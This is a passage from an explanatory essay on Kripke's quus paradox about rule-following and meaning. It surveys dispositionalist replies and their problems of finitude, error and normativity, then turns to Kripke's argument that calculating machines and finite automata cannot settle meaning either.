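# Kripke's quus paradox and whether machines can have concepts

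## What is the quus puzzle?

The quus puzzle is an argument about meaning that the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke asked what makes it true that a person who says "plus" means addition, rather than another operation that would have given the same answers so far. He argued that nothing the person has done, thought or felt, and nothing she is inclined to do, settles which operation she means. The same reasoning applies to other words and to thoughts. Kripke also applied it to calculating machines, and other philosophers have since used it to deny that computers, brains or language models (programs that produce text after training on a great deal of it) grasp concepts. It is an odd argument to use against machines, because it seems to apply equally to people.

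### The sum and the sceptic

Suppose that a speaker has done many sums in her life, but never one with a number above 56. The limit is absurdly low, but everybody has one somewhere, since nobody lives long enough to add every pair of numbers. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She works it out, answers 125, and checks her working. A sceptic, whom Kripke calls "bizarre", tells her that she should have said 5. In the past, he suggests, she used "plus" for a function called quus, and if she wants to go on using the word as she always has, 5 is the right answer. Kripke defines the function, which he also calls quaddition, like this:

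x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The cut-off applies to the inputs, not the result, so 55 quus 55 is 110, the same as 55 plus 55. Here is part of the speaker's record, with the new sum at the bottom. The last column shows another invented function, which adds numbers below 57 and multiplies otherwise.

| Question | Plus | Quus | Add below 57, otherwise multiply |
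|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 30 and 26 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 (new) | 125 | 5 | 3,876 |

Only the bottom row separates the columns, and the bottom row is not part of her past. Further columns are easy to come by. Put 6 in place of 5 in the definition of quus, then 7, then 8, and each change gives a new function that fits everything she has done. Nor does the trick depend on the clumsy "otherwise". Call the pairs she has added (a₁, b₁) up to (aₙ, bₙ), choose any positive whole number c, and take

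f(x, y) = x + y + c × [(x − a₁)² + (y − b₁)²] × … × [(x − aₙ)² + (y − bₙ)²]

For a pair she has already added, one of the brackets is zero, so f equals the sum. For every other pair of whole numbers, all the brackets are positive, so f is greater than the sum. Each value of c gives a different function that fits her past additions perfectly. A function is quus-like if it agrees with the intended one on some finite set of cases and differs elsewhere.

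The speaker never told herself that 68 + 57 should come out as 125. She thinks she is applying the same function as before to a new case, but the sceptic asks which function that was. Kripke concedes that "I gave myself only a finite number of examples", in a passage that Sider's teaching handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* puts at the start of the puzzle.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is also metalinguistically correct, meaning correct as a use of the sign "+", if the speaker means addition by "+". The sceptic challenges only the assumption that she does. He grants that she remembers everything she did and calculates faultlessly. Kripke even agrees that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but he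 argues that something about her past use of the sign must then show it to be false, and he asks what that is.

The sceptic starts with what the speaker meant in the past because he needs words with settled meanings to state his case. His argument then extends to the present. If no fact about the speaker yesterday made it true that she meant plus, no fact about her today does either. The sceptic concludes that there is "no such thing as meaning anything by any word". Kripke found that conclusion intolerable, and in much of his book he looks for a way to go on talking about meaning in spite of it.

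The puzzle does not need numbers, though arithmetic makes the example clear. Verheggen retells Kripke's case of the "tabair" in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* (2024). A tabair is any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is. If someone has never seen furniture there, her past uses of the word "table" fit either meaning, table or tabair, and she presumably did not have the Eiffel Tower in mind when she learned the word.

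### Wittgenstein's pupil

Kripke found the puzzle in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 185, a teacher trains a pupil to write out number series on command and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then has him continue the series "+2" beyond 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Going back over the old examples doesn't help, because the pupil accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 up to 3000.

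The teacher may insist that he meant the pupil to write 1002. If asked whether he also meant 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034, he will say that he meant the pupil to write the next but one number after every number, and that all these steps follow from that. But he and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence. Section 201 states the difficulty generally: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since anything a person does will fit the rule on some reading of it. The same act will break the rule on some other reading, and then it no longer makes sense to talk of keeping or breaking it.

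Kripke's version is harsher in one respect. Wittgenstein's pupil writes 1004, so the teacher can see that something has gone wrong. Kripke's speaker says 125 like everybody else, but the sceptic still asks what makes that the answer she was committed to.

It is disputed whether Wittgenstein would have recognised the argument as his own. Kripke offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and *Wittgenstein and meaning*, a chapter in a book on Kripke, points out that he also denied speaking for himself. Commentators "almost unanimously rejected" the interpretation, Verheggen reports. Their chief complaint was that Kripke neglected the passage immediately after the paradox, where Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding and says that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". Most of them conclude that Wittgenstein wanted to dissolve the paradox by exposing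 a mistaken assumption behind it, not to solve a sceptical problem. They may well be right about Wittgenstein, but that would not answer the sceptic, so philosophers soon took up the problem anyway.

### What an answer must do

To refute the sceptic, one would have to produce a meaning-constituting fact, which is the fact, if there is one, that makes it true that the speaker means one thing and not another. Kripke requires that this fact be what "constitutes my meaning plus, not quus" and that it show "how I am justified in giving the answer '125'".

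The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the first of these the extensionality condition. The fact must pick out the right answer in every case, including 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, and 125 for 68 + 57. Words outside arithmetic also apply to an unlimited number of cases. If someone means horse by "horse", then, as Paul Boghossian observed in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), the word applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, but not to cows in either place. Few philosophers dispute this condition, since a sound that nobody could use wrongly would have no meaning.

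The second condition, normativity, is that the fact must show what the speaker should answer, or is justified in answering, and not only what she will answer. Suppose a pattern in her blood chemistry happened to match the addition table for every pair of numbers. The pattern would distinguish plus from quus, but it would give her no reason to say 125.

Philosophers have long disputed how much the normativity condition requires. On a strong reading, a speaker who means addition by "plus" is obliged to answer 125, and Kripke's remark that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive" encourages this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Hattiangadi, Wikforss and Glüer among the critics who deny that meaning is normative. Martin Kusch instead emphasises that the speaker's state must guide her towards the answer, and that she must be able to cite it in her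 defence, so that the answer is not a leap in the dark. Boghossian requires the least. For him "normativity" is a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, and one must be able to read those conditions off whatever gives the word its meaning. This comes close to making the second condition part of the first, but it has the advantage that hardly anyone can reject it. Even this requirement is a problem for the most popular candidate, the speaker's dispositions, since a disposition to say something implies only that she will say it.

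### A question about facts or about knowledge?

Boghossian argues that Kripke's sceptic is questioning whether there is any fact about what a speaker means, not whether she can know it. Much of the dialogue still sounds like a dispute about knowledge, because the speaker tries to answer the sceptic and runs out of evidence. But a sceptic about knowledge points to the limits of what people can find out, while Kripke's sceptic removes those limits and gives the speaker complete access to her own behavioural, mental and physical history. If she still cannot find anything that makes it true that she meant plus, the natural explanation is that there is nothing to find. Kripke wrote that even an all-knowing God would be unable to tell what she meant, then added that talk of such a being was "merely a dramatic device" for denying that there is any fact of the matter.

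Alexander Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), gives a simpler version of the argument that does not mention knowledge or justification. If a speaker means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her dispositions or her social history constitutes her meaning it. No such fact does, so she does not mean addition by "+".

Hannah Ginsborg thinks the standard reading leaves out something important, which is doubt about what the speaker knows. In *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024), Ginsborg starts from the speaker's inability to know that her present answer conforms to her earlier uses of the word. Ginsborg models this on Descartes, who cannot rule out that he is dreaming and so does not know that he is sitting by the fire. Similarly, the speaker cannot rule out quus, and so does not know that 125 is the way to go on. Ginsborg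 then adds the premise that to mean something by an expression, one has to know how to go on with it. It follows that the speaker means nothing by "plus", which is also the conclusion on the standard reading.

Her main reason is that the standard reading makes the sceptic too easy to answer. If the sceptic asks what fact makes it true that someone means plus, one can reply that meaning plus is itself a basic fact, which reduces to nothing else. Miller answers that this reply is hard to defend, because it has to explain how a single state can have two features. People can usually say what they mean without inferring it from evidence, yet their later behaviour can show that they were wrong, much as it can for a claim to be brave. If someone began confidently answering 5 to sums of numbers above some threshold, and there was no good explanation, this would show that she had not meant addition.

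The passage about the dramatic device favours Miller's reading of what Kripke intended. Miller's philosophical argument shows that the easy answer has serious drawbacks, but not that it fails. The choice of reading also affects what would count as a reply to the sceptic. Ginsborg holds that a speaker can know how to go on with a word without relying on any knowledge of what she meant by it before. If so, the speaker can answer the sceptic without producing a fact that constitutes her meaning.

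### Hume's problem and Goodman's

The puzzle resembles two others about going beyond a finite set of examples. One is from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what entitles anyone to expect that the future will be like the past, for example that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. Hume's doubt is about what will happen, whereas Kripke's sceptic can grant that the speaker knows she will say 125, and that she would say it every time anyone asked. He will still ask whether 125 is what her past meaning required.

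Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is closer to Kripke's puzzle. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to green things before some chosen moment and to blue things from then on. Until that moment, all the grass anyone has seen is both green and grue. Goodman asked why we should predict that grass will stay green rather than stay grue, which would mean turning blue. Kripke noticed the likeness, and Ian Hacking's *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) begins from his way of marking the difference. Kripke's question is about the word "green" rather than about grass. Perhaps the speaker always meant grue by "green", in which case she ought to call the sky green after the chosen moment. This doubt can arise even if nothing changes colour. Goodman also assumed that "green" and "grue" each have a definite meaning, since otherwise there would not be two predictions to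 choose between, and Kripke's sceptic questions that assumption.

Kripke called the puzzle the most radical and original sceptical problem that philosophy had seen. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds this hard to reconcile with his own comparisons to Hume, Goodman, Quine and Berkeley. The complaint is fair about the puzzle's form, because Goodman had already fitted a strange hypothesis to finite data. Kripke applied this method to the meaning of the words anyone would need to state a hypothesis.

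### From words to concepts

Boghossian argues that the sceptic's conclusion cannot be limited to language. If thoughts get their content from language, as Wilfrid Sellars held, then without facts about what words mean there are no facts about what people think. If words get their meaning from thoughts, as Paul Grice held, then "plus" could get its meaning from the speaker's thought of addition, and the sceptic must show that thoughts have no content in order to show that words have no meaning. That would take a separate argument about thoughts, and Colin McGinn had objected in 1984 that Kripke never gave one.

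McGinn doubted that anyone could apply the normativity requirement to concepts. He took using a word wrongly to be using it with a different meaning from the one originally intended, without noticing the change. He thought this couldn't happen with a concept, because a concept with a different content is a different concept. Boghossian replies that McGinn has misidentified the requirement. If normativity were only a matter of keeping the same meaning over time, any theory that assigned meanings at each moment would satisfy it, however crazy the assignments. Boghossian takes the requirement to be that a meaningful item has conditions of correct use at the time of use, and thoughts have these as plainly as words do. For example, the thought that there is a horse in the field is right about some fields and wrong about others.

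The sceptic can therefore ask the same question about thoughts. Some state or event in the thinker carries the thought, so what determines the cases in which it is correct? Appealing to another thought raises the same question about that thought. A thinker has had only finitely many episodes of thinking, just as they have done only finitely many sums. Feelings don't determine what is correct in new cases, and appealing to dispositions raises the same problems as it did for words. The sceptic's argument assumes only that thoughts have such a carrier, not that the carrier is a sentence in an inner language or has any internal structure. Boghossian finds this assumption very natural but admits that someone could contest it.

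The puzzle therefore applies to concepts, because having a concept, in the sense at issue, means being in a state that has a standard of correct application, including to cases never met. This is also why the usual label, "rule-following", can mislead. Following a rule in the ordinary sense means acting because of a rule one has grasped, not merely behaving in a way that fits it. A chess player following the rule for castling, for example, has to know what it permits. Grasping a rule already requires thoughts with content, so it cannot be what gives thoughts their content.

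This reasoning does not depend on the content belonging to a human mind. In a later paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boghossian remarked that the sceptical arguments would apply to "anything said to possess content". A pocket calculator has a finite number of parts and will wear out after a finite number of sums. A neural network, a program whose internal settings are adjusted during training to fit examples, has been trained on a finite number of examples and has produced a finite number of outputs. Either device's record fits addition, but it also fits endlessly many quus-like functions. If the device has the concept of addition, there must be a standard by which 125 is its right answer to a sum it has never processed and 5 is a mistake. The puzzle is what, in the device or around it, would make it true that it has that standard and not another.

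## Why do past use, instructions and dispositions not settle what a person means?

Kripke's sceptic lets the speaker cite any fact about herself to show that she means plus rather than quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten candidates in Kripke's book, including her past answers and the suggestion that meaning plus is a primitive state, which nothing else explains. Most are ordinary facts about what she has done, what has gone through her mind, or what she would do if asked.

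### Past answers

Her past answers fit quus as well as plus, so we cannot tell from them which she meant. The problem would remain even if 68 + 57 were not new to her, because a hundred past answers of 125 would not establish that 125 is right the next time.

Andrea Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that having already worked out 68 + 57 would not settle what a person means. Take a function that gives the sum of two numbers up to the present moment and 5 from now on. A hundred past answers of 125 fit that function perfectly, yet its value for 68 and 57 is now 5. Kripke made a similar point in a footnote. Even if he had thought of every case in the addition table and told himself to reply "125" when asked about 68 + 57, the sceptic could still give those directions a non-standard reading. The puzzle therefore does not depend on a shortage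 of past sums, although the shortage makes it easier to state.

### Instructions and the regress of interpretations

People learn addition as a method, not by memorising a list of answers. The speaker may therefore protest that she has been following the method she learned, "engraved on my mind as on a slate". In Kripke's example, she adds x and y by counting out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushing the heaps together, and counting the result.

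The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. She has never joined heaps that large, so she has also quounted everything she has ever counted. If she quounts the heap made from 68 marbles and 57 marbles, she gets 5.

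She could instead appeal to the law that adding 1 to the second number always raises the sum by 1. Quus breaks this law, since 56 quus 56 is 112 but 56 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic will reply that she has also applied the word "always" only to a limited range of numbers, and perhaps she meant "always, within that range". The column method she learned at school doesn't help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "carry" as easily as "count".

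A person has to understand any instruction in one particular way. If she needs a further instruction to fix how she understood the first, the same question arises about the further one, and so on without end. If she claims that nobody could misread some instruction, she has to explain why, and that explanation would already solve the sceptic's problem.

### Images, feelings and abstract objects

Kripke also considered things other than instructions that might be in the speaker's mind, such as mental images. Wittgenstein had imagined a person who pictures a cube whenever he hears the word "cube". Some ways of projecting that picture onto the world would make it fit a triangular prism, even though it seems to rule the prism out, and the picture does not determine which way to use. An image of two heaps of marbles merging would likewise not determine how the speaker should answer 68 + 57.

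Even if meaning plus has its own distinctive feeling, which she can recognise by looking inward, that feeling would not help her decide whether to answer 125 or 5. Kripke imagined having a special kind of headache whenever he thought of the plus sign. The headache would not help him work out which answer to give. The same is true of a subtler feeling, because a feeling has no bearing on sums unless someone takes it as a sign of something, and then it needs interpreting, as the instruction did.

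The German logician Gottlob Frege held that words express senses, which are abstract objects that exist independently of minds and determine what the words refer to. This improves on the other candidates in one respect, because the sense of "plus" picks out addition, and addition gives 125 for 68 and 57 whatever anyone thinks. But another sense picks out quaddition, and Frege's theory does not explain what makes the speaker grasp the first sense rather than the second. Whatever in her mind amounts to grasping a sense is finite, and Kripke asked why it could not equally be a grasp of the sense that picks out quaddition.

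### What she would have said

Dispositions are a more promising candidate. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. In the same way, the speaker would have said 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year. Reductive dispositionalism is the view that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum. It is reductive because it explains meaning without mentioning meaning, intention or understanding. A defender who uses one of those notions in the explanation has assumed what the sceptic wanted explained.

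The dispositional view rules out the original quus hypothesis, since the speaker was never inclined to answer 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following Boghossian, that Kripke's objections also apply to related theories, which locate a word's meaning either in the inferences people are disposed to draw with it or in the things that would cause them to use it. These are two of the most popular approaches to meaning in contemporary philosophy.

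### The finitude problem

People are not disposed to add every pair of numbers, because some numbers are too long even to read. At one digit a second, reading a number with a billion billion billion digits would take far longer than the present age of the universe. The sceptic can therefore raise the cut-off, so that quus agrees with addition for all pairs small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. All the speaker's dispositions then fit both addition and quus.

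One natural response is that a person who meant addition would give the sum of even very large numbers if she lived long enough and had a big enough brain. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person would do if someone stuffed her skull with extra brain matter. She might go insane, or start answering in a quus-like way. One could add the condition that she carries out her original intentions towards the large numbers. She would then give the sum if she had meant addition, but whether she had meant addition is the point in dispute.

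Simon Blackburn answered in 1984 that ordinary dispositions also cover endlessly many cases. A glass's fragility on Earth seems to include its potential to break at endlessly many places and times, even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. A speaker's disposition to add might likewise extend to enormous numbers, because the answer she would accept is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she already uses.

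Boghossian, in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015), denied that the speaker's case is like the glass's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that one can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing anything about the glass, but to imagine the speaker adding numbers beyond her reach, one may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but nobody would conclude that she is now disposed to win the world championship. Blackburn's appeal to procedures does not help either, because using a procedure is following a rule, and the dispositions were supposed to explain which rule she follows.

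Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) avoids the need for a giant brain by breaking the addition of long numbers into small steps, each of which adds two digits and perhaps a carried 1. A speaker might die before finishing a very long sum, but she is disposed to perform each step if someone presents it to her. Warren calls this a composite disposition to give the answer that the steps would yield together. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) gives the example of a man who adds two fifteen-digit numbers so slowly that he will die before he reaches the fourteenth column, although he can still add the 1 and the 3 he would find there.

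This answer is better than Blackburn's because it relies only on what the speaker can do as she is, but it is incomplete. If a number is too long for her to read, she cannot find the relevant column, so it is doubtful that she has a disposition to add the digits in it. We could say instead that she is disposed to add any two digits put in front of her. The sceptic will then ask why her meaning depends on repeating those steps without end, rather than on stopping after some vast number of columns and giving 5. To answer him, we have to say what would count as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Warren accepts that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of error.

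### The error problem

Suppose Smith never carries when he does sums. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes down 8, adds the other two digits, and answers 28. He gets 12 + 10 right, since there is nothing to carry, but he answers 32 when asked for 27 + 15. Most people would say that Smith means addition and is bad at it. But if what he means is just a matter of his dispositions, he means a different function, addition without carrying, and he computes it perfectly. Similarly, someone who tends to call cows "horses" on foggy nights would mean something like "horse, or cow in fog" by the word "horse".

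Warren's solution is to count only some dispositions. On his account, a speaker means addition, despite occasional slips, if she would answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and her answers are stable, meaning that the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she repeats the problem. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, so situations in which she is drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals don't count.

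Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, uses the example of a speaker on a foggy night to object to Warren's account. Berg argues that the speaker is not in a normal situation, so it is unclear how her dispositions in normal situations settle what she means there. This objection seems too quick. Just as a glass packed in straw is still fragile, a speaker peering into the fog may still be disposed to call cows "cows" in daylight.

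Smith is a harder case for Warren. He is sober and well rested, he drops the carry every time, and when he checks his work he gets 28 again. His answers meet Warren's conditions for meaning addition without carrying. Warren could accept that Smith uses the sign in his own way, but then a person could not be thoroughly and consistently wrong about sums. Berg gives a similar example from outside arithmetic, in which a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches calls both "elms", even in good light and with a clear head. On Warren's account she means "elm or beech", although she believes that elms and beeches are different trees and that the word applies to only one of them.

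Berg also argues that Warren's tests admit functions they should exclude. Suppose the speaker tries 68 + 57 repeatedly and answers 125 each time. Now define temporal quaddition, on which the right answer is 5 on every try whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth and so on) and 125 on the others. Her answers disagree with this function only on the prime tries, which make up 25 of the first 100 tries and about 8 per cent of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. By the test of stability, she means temporal quaddition as much as she means addition.

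Warren could require the closest fit, which would favour addition here because it matches every try. But real speakers sometimes make mistakes, and a function with those mistakes built in will always fit their answers better than addition does. Under a test strict enough to exclude temporal quaddition, every mistake would therefore be a correct answer to some other question. Something besides fit has to decide between the functions, and simplicity is the obvious suggestion.

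Henry Jackman offers a more promising reply to the case of Smith. In a 2024 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that Kripke refuted only an atomistic version of dispositionalism, which ties the meaning of each expression to a single disposition to use it. On a holistic version, what someone means depends on all their dispositions together, so Smith's written sums would be only part of the evidence. If Smith tips two bags of 19 marbles into a bowl and counts them, he gets 38, and he may well agree that counting and adding ought to match. Perhaps his dispositions as a whole fit addition better than they fit addition without carrying.

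This allows for error, because one disposition can conflict with the others. But something must determine which one is in error. Smith may do written sums every day and hardly ever count marbles, so one cannot simply go with the majority. One could look at how he responds to correction, but people can be talked out of right answers as well as wrong ones.

Guardo's Privilege Argument, which develops brief remarks by Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi, raises a difficulty that Guardo thinks faces every version of dispositionalism. A speaker may be disposed to answer 125 when sober and 5 on LSD. She has both dispositions now, even if she never takes the drug. A dispositionalist has to explain why the first contributes to what she means and the second does not. Appealing to the fact that 125 is the right answer would be circular, because it is right only if she means addition, and her dispositions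 were supposed to explain what she means.

Guardo argues that appealing to ideal conditions does not help either, since there are several ways to specify them. If they include a much larger brain, the speaker may give the sum every time, but not because of anything about her as she is. Similarly, a diamond cup would break easily if someone first gave it the structure of ordinary glass, but that does not make it fragile. If the conditions include only a long life and plenty of pencils and paper, she keeps her actual brain and any incurable habits of making mistakes. Choosing a third set of conditions because her actual dispositions match addition under them would again assume that she means addition.

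Warren's definition of normal conditions is not circular in this way, because it does not mention addition and he explains interference by reference to the conditions in which human cognitive abilities evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another version of the circularity objection. For normal conditions to guarantee that someone who gives the sum is answering correctly, they must rule out her meaning any of the endless quus-like functions, and it is hard to see how a description that does not mention meaning could rule them all out. A dispositionalist can reply that having the right disposition just is meaning addition, so there is nothing left to rule out.

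That answer is consistent, but it takes for granted the identity that Guardo wants explained. When chemists identify water with H₂O, the structure of the molecules explains why water freezes at 0 °C and becomes less dense as it freezes. A comparable theory of meaning would explain why 125 is correct and 5 is a mistake. At most, Warren's conditions could show that if clear-headed dispositions fix what people mean, people mean roughly what they think they mean.

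In *Meaning* (1998), the dispositionalist Paul Horwich argues that a word has its meaning because of a basic regularity that explains its overall use. He denies that we must be able to read off from that regularity which things the word applies to, because once a word means horse, it is trivial that it applies to horses and to nothing else. This is a serious challenge to the way Kripke and Boghossian set up the problem. But the sceptic can reply that once "plus" means quus, it is just as trivial that 5 is the right answer to 68 + 57. Horwich still needs a reason for matching the regularity in the speaker's use with addition rather than with a quus-like function.

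### The normativity problem

Even if both problems were solved, and the speaker was disposed to give the sum of any two numbers without fail, Kripke would object that her disposition settles only what she will say, not what she should say. He considered this the fundamental objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that "almost all objections to the dispositional account boil down to this one".

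Hattiangadi, who denies that meaning has any such "should" built into it, distinguishes meeting a standard from having an obligation to meet it. A plank may be shorter than two metres, but it does not follow that anybody ought to lengthen it. Likewise, 5 is not the sum of 68 and 57, but it does not follow that the speaker ought not to say "5". If she wants to tell the truth, she ought to say "125", but that "ought" comes from what she wants. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who also reject this "should", distinguish the claim that norms give words their meanings from the claim that words, once they have meanings, impose norms on speakers. Kripke's objection depends on the second claim.

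Daniel Whiting defends a less demanding version of the view that meaning is normative. He holds that meaning permits a speaker to apply words correctly and obliges her not to apply them incorrectly. This avoids the absurd result that meaning horse by "horse" would oblige her to say the word whenever she saw one. Whiting adds that other considerations can override both the permission and the obligation. If a gunman threatens to shoot unless she says that 68 + 57 is 5, she should say it, even though she has a reason not to.

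Hattiangadi's side has the stronger argument, at least about dispositions. The reason not to say 5 can come from a general duty not to mislead people, or from the speaker's interest in getting her sums right, and these would explain Whiting's cases without an obligation that comes from meaning. If that is right, meaning does not create obligations, so a dispositionalist does not have to derive them from dispositions, and the strong form of the normativity objection fails.

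The objection can also be made about knowledge. Guardo (2020), in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, reads Kripke's normativity argument this way, and finds it much stronger against theories of what a speaker has in mind than against theories of what a word means in a language. People usually know what they mean without studying their own behaviour, but they might need a long series of tests to discover how they are disposed to answer sums. This is a real difficulty for someone who thinks that what a speaker has in mind is just a set of dispositions, but it is not decisive. People can often say what they would do without running tests, and a fact may be easy to know under one description and hard to know under another.

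Even if meaning imposes no obligations, answers can still be correct or incorrect. Boghossian's weak reading of normativity, which he reaffirms in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* (2022), requires no more than that. Berg's objection to dispositionalism relies only on this distinction. Warren admits that mistakes may still occur in normal situations, and Berg asks what makes them mistakes. The standard can't be the speaker's dispositions in normal situations, because those dispositions produced the mistakes. If the standard is something else, her dispositions don't settle what she means. Warren can answer that a rare slip goes against what she does in the overwhelming majority of cases. But he then faces the earlier problems of Smith, who makes the same mistake every time, and temporal quaddition, which also fits the overwhelming majority of cases.

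One could also keep the dispositions and give up the distinction. In *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025), Guardo proposes to explain meaning by agreement between people's dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, by the stability of her own. People who respond alike can coordinate, and so communicate, whether or not any response is correct. But Guardo accepts Kripke's sceptical conclusion that nobody intends one thing rather than another by a word.

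### Which problem is hardest?

The error problem is the hardest of the three to solve. The finitude problem is the most vivid, but Warren's composite dispositions do much to reduce it, and the part that remains is about which continuation of the speaker's steps would be a mistake. The strong form of the normativity problem relies on obligations that a dispositionalist can reasonably deny. The weak form requires only that some answers be wrong, which is the error problem again.

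To solve the error problem, a dispositionalist has to separate the dispositions that show what Smith means from those that lead him into error, without relying on what he means. Jackman's holism offers the best starting point because it allows some of Smith's dispositions to count against others, but it does not yet include a principle for deciding which should override the others. Guardo does not claim to have shown that no such principle exists, and Kripke's objections to the simpler versions of dispositionalism did not show this either. But the principle will have to appeal to more than the fact that a speaker would give certain answers, however many and however reliably.

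## Why does Kripke think a calculating machine is no better off?

People get tired and forget to carry, and a calculating machine seems more reliable. The speaker might therefore answer the sceptic by building a machine that adds and saying that by "plus" she means whatever function it computes. Or she might say her own brain is a machine of that kind. Kripke discusses this reply in a few pages of his 1982 book, where he distinguishes between two things people call a machine, a program and the physical device that runs it.

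The program doesn't help her, because the sceptic can reinterpret its instructions as he did hers. The physical device is more promising, because it will do the same thing however anyone reads the instructions. The lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* sum up Kripke's objections to it. The device is finite, like the speaker, and it can break, in which case we need a reason to call it broken rather than say it did what it was supposed to do.

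In a long footnote in the same pages, Kripke suggests that these points also count against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal or computational role and not by what it is made of. He developed the suggestion in "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", a lecture he gave in Austria on 23 August 1984, which seems never to have been published. The Saul Kripke Center's *Archive* page lists it among the material scholars can ask to consult, and Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, still describes Kripke's talks on the subject as unpublished. Most philosophers know the argument from two accounts based on a transcript, Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) and John Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016). Burgess points out that in the lecture, unlike the book, Kripke was speaking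 for himself and not for Wittgenstein.

Functionalists often explain their view by comparing the mind to software. In Burgess's example, an old mechanical adder carries a 1 by turning a gear, and an electronic one does it by sending a pulse. Carrying is therefore not identical to either process, though each machine uses some physical process to do it. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are related to brains in this way. If he was right, to mean addition by "plus" might be to run a program for addition, and that would be the fact the sceptic asks for.

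Kripke attacked functionalism where it seems strongest, on meaning and belief, which have no obvious feeling attached to them. He also thought that getting a sensation like pain out of a functional role was like getting water out of a stone, but he regarded this complaint as familiar and did not dwell on it.

### A machine with a limited memory

Kripke argued that a brain has limited storage, so the realistic comparison is with a finite automaton, an idealised machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such a machine can add any two numbers, but it cannot multiply every pair. It therefore fails the obvious test for a multiplication program, which is that it gives the product of any two numbers. Burgess reports that Kripke spent a considerable part of the lecture explaining why a finite automaton has this limit.

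Suppose the machine receives two numbers one column at a time, starting with the units, and writes one digit of the answer after each column. To add, it needs only two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1", since two digits and a carried 1 never come to more than 19. Given 68 and 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and goes into the state "carry 1". Then it adds 6, 5 and the carried 1, writes 2 and stays in "carry 1". It treats the empty next column as two zeros and writes the carried 1, so the answer is 125. The same two states are enough for numbers of any length.

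When a machine of this kind multiplies 1,000 by 1,000, it reads three columns of zeros, then a column with two 1s, and after that only empty columns. The answer, 1,000,000, has six zeros before the 1, so after writing a zero for the column with the 1s, the machine still has to write two more zeros and then a 1. The empty columns don't indicate when to stop writing zeros. If each number is a 1 followed by n zeros, the machine has to write n − 1 more zeros and then the 1. It can keep track of its progress only by being in a different state at each of these n steps. If it returned to an earlier state too soon, it would repeat what it did the first time and write zeros forever. A machine with 1,000 states will therefore fail, at the latest, when it has to multiply a 1 followed by 1,001 zeros by itself, and a machine with more states will also fail once the numbers are long enough.

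The difficulty arises because both numbers can be of any length. A finite automaton can multiply any number by 7, because the carry is never more than 6. But it could not even add if it had to read all of the first number before any of the second, because it would have to store a number of any length.

If running a program for multiplication means giving the product of every pair of numbers, then no brain runs one. On its own, this is a weak objection to functionalism, because people do long multiplications on paper, and a finite automaton with an endless supply of paper no longer has a limited memory. The argument also doesn't apply to addition, which was Kripke's own example. But it rules out one easy answer, and it matters again when someone tries to say what a machine would do if it never wore out.

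### Machines that break down

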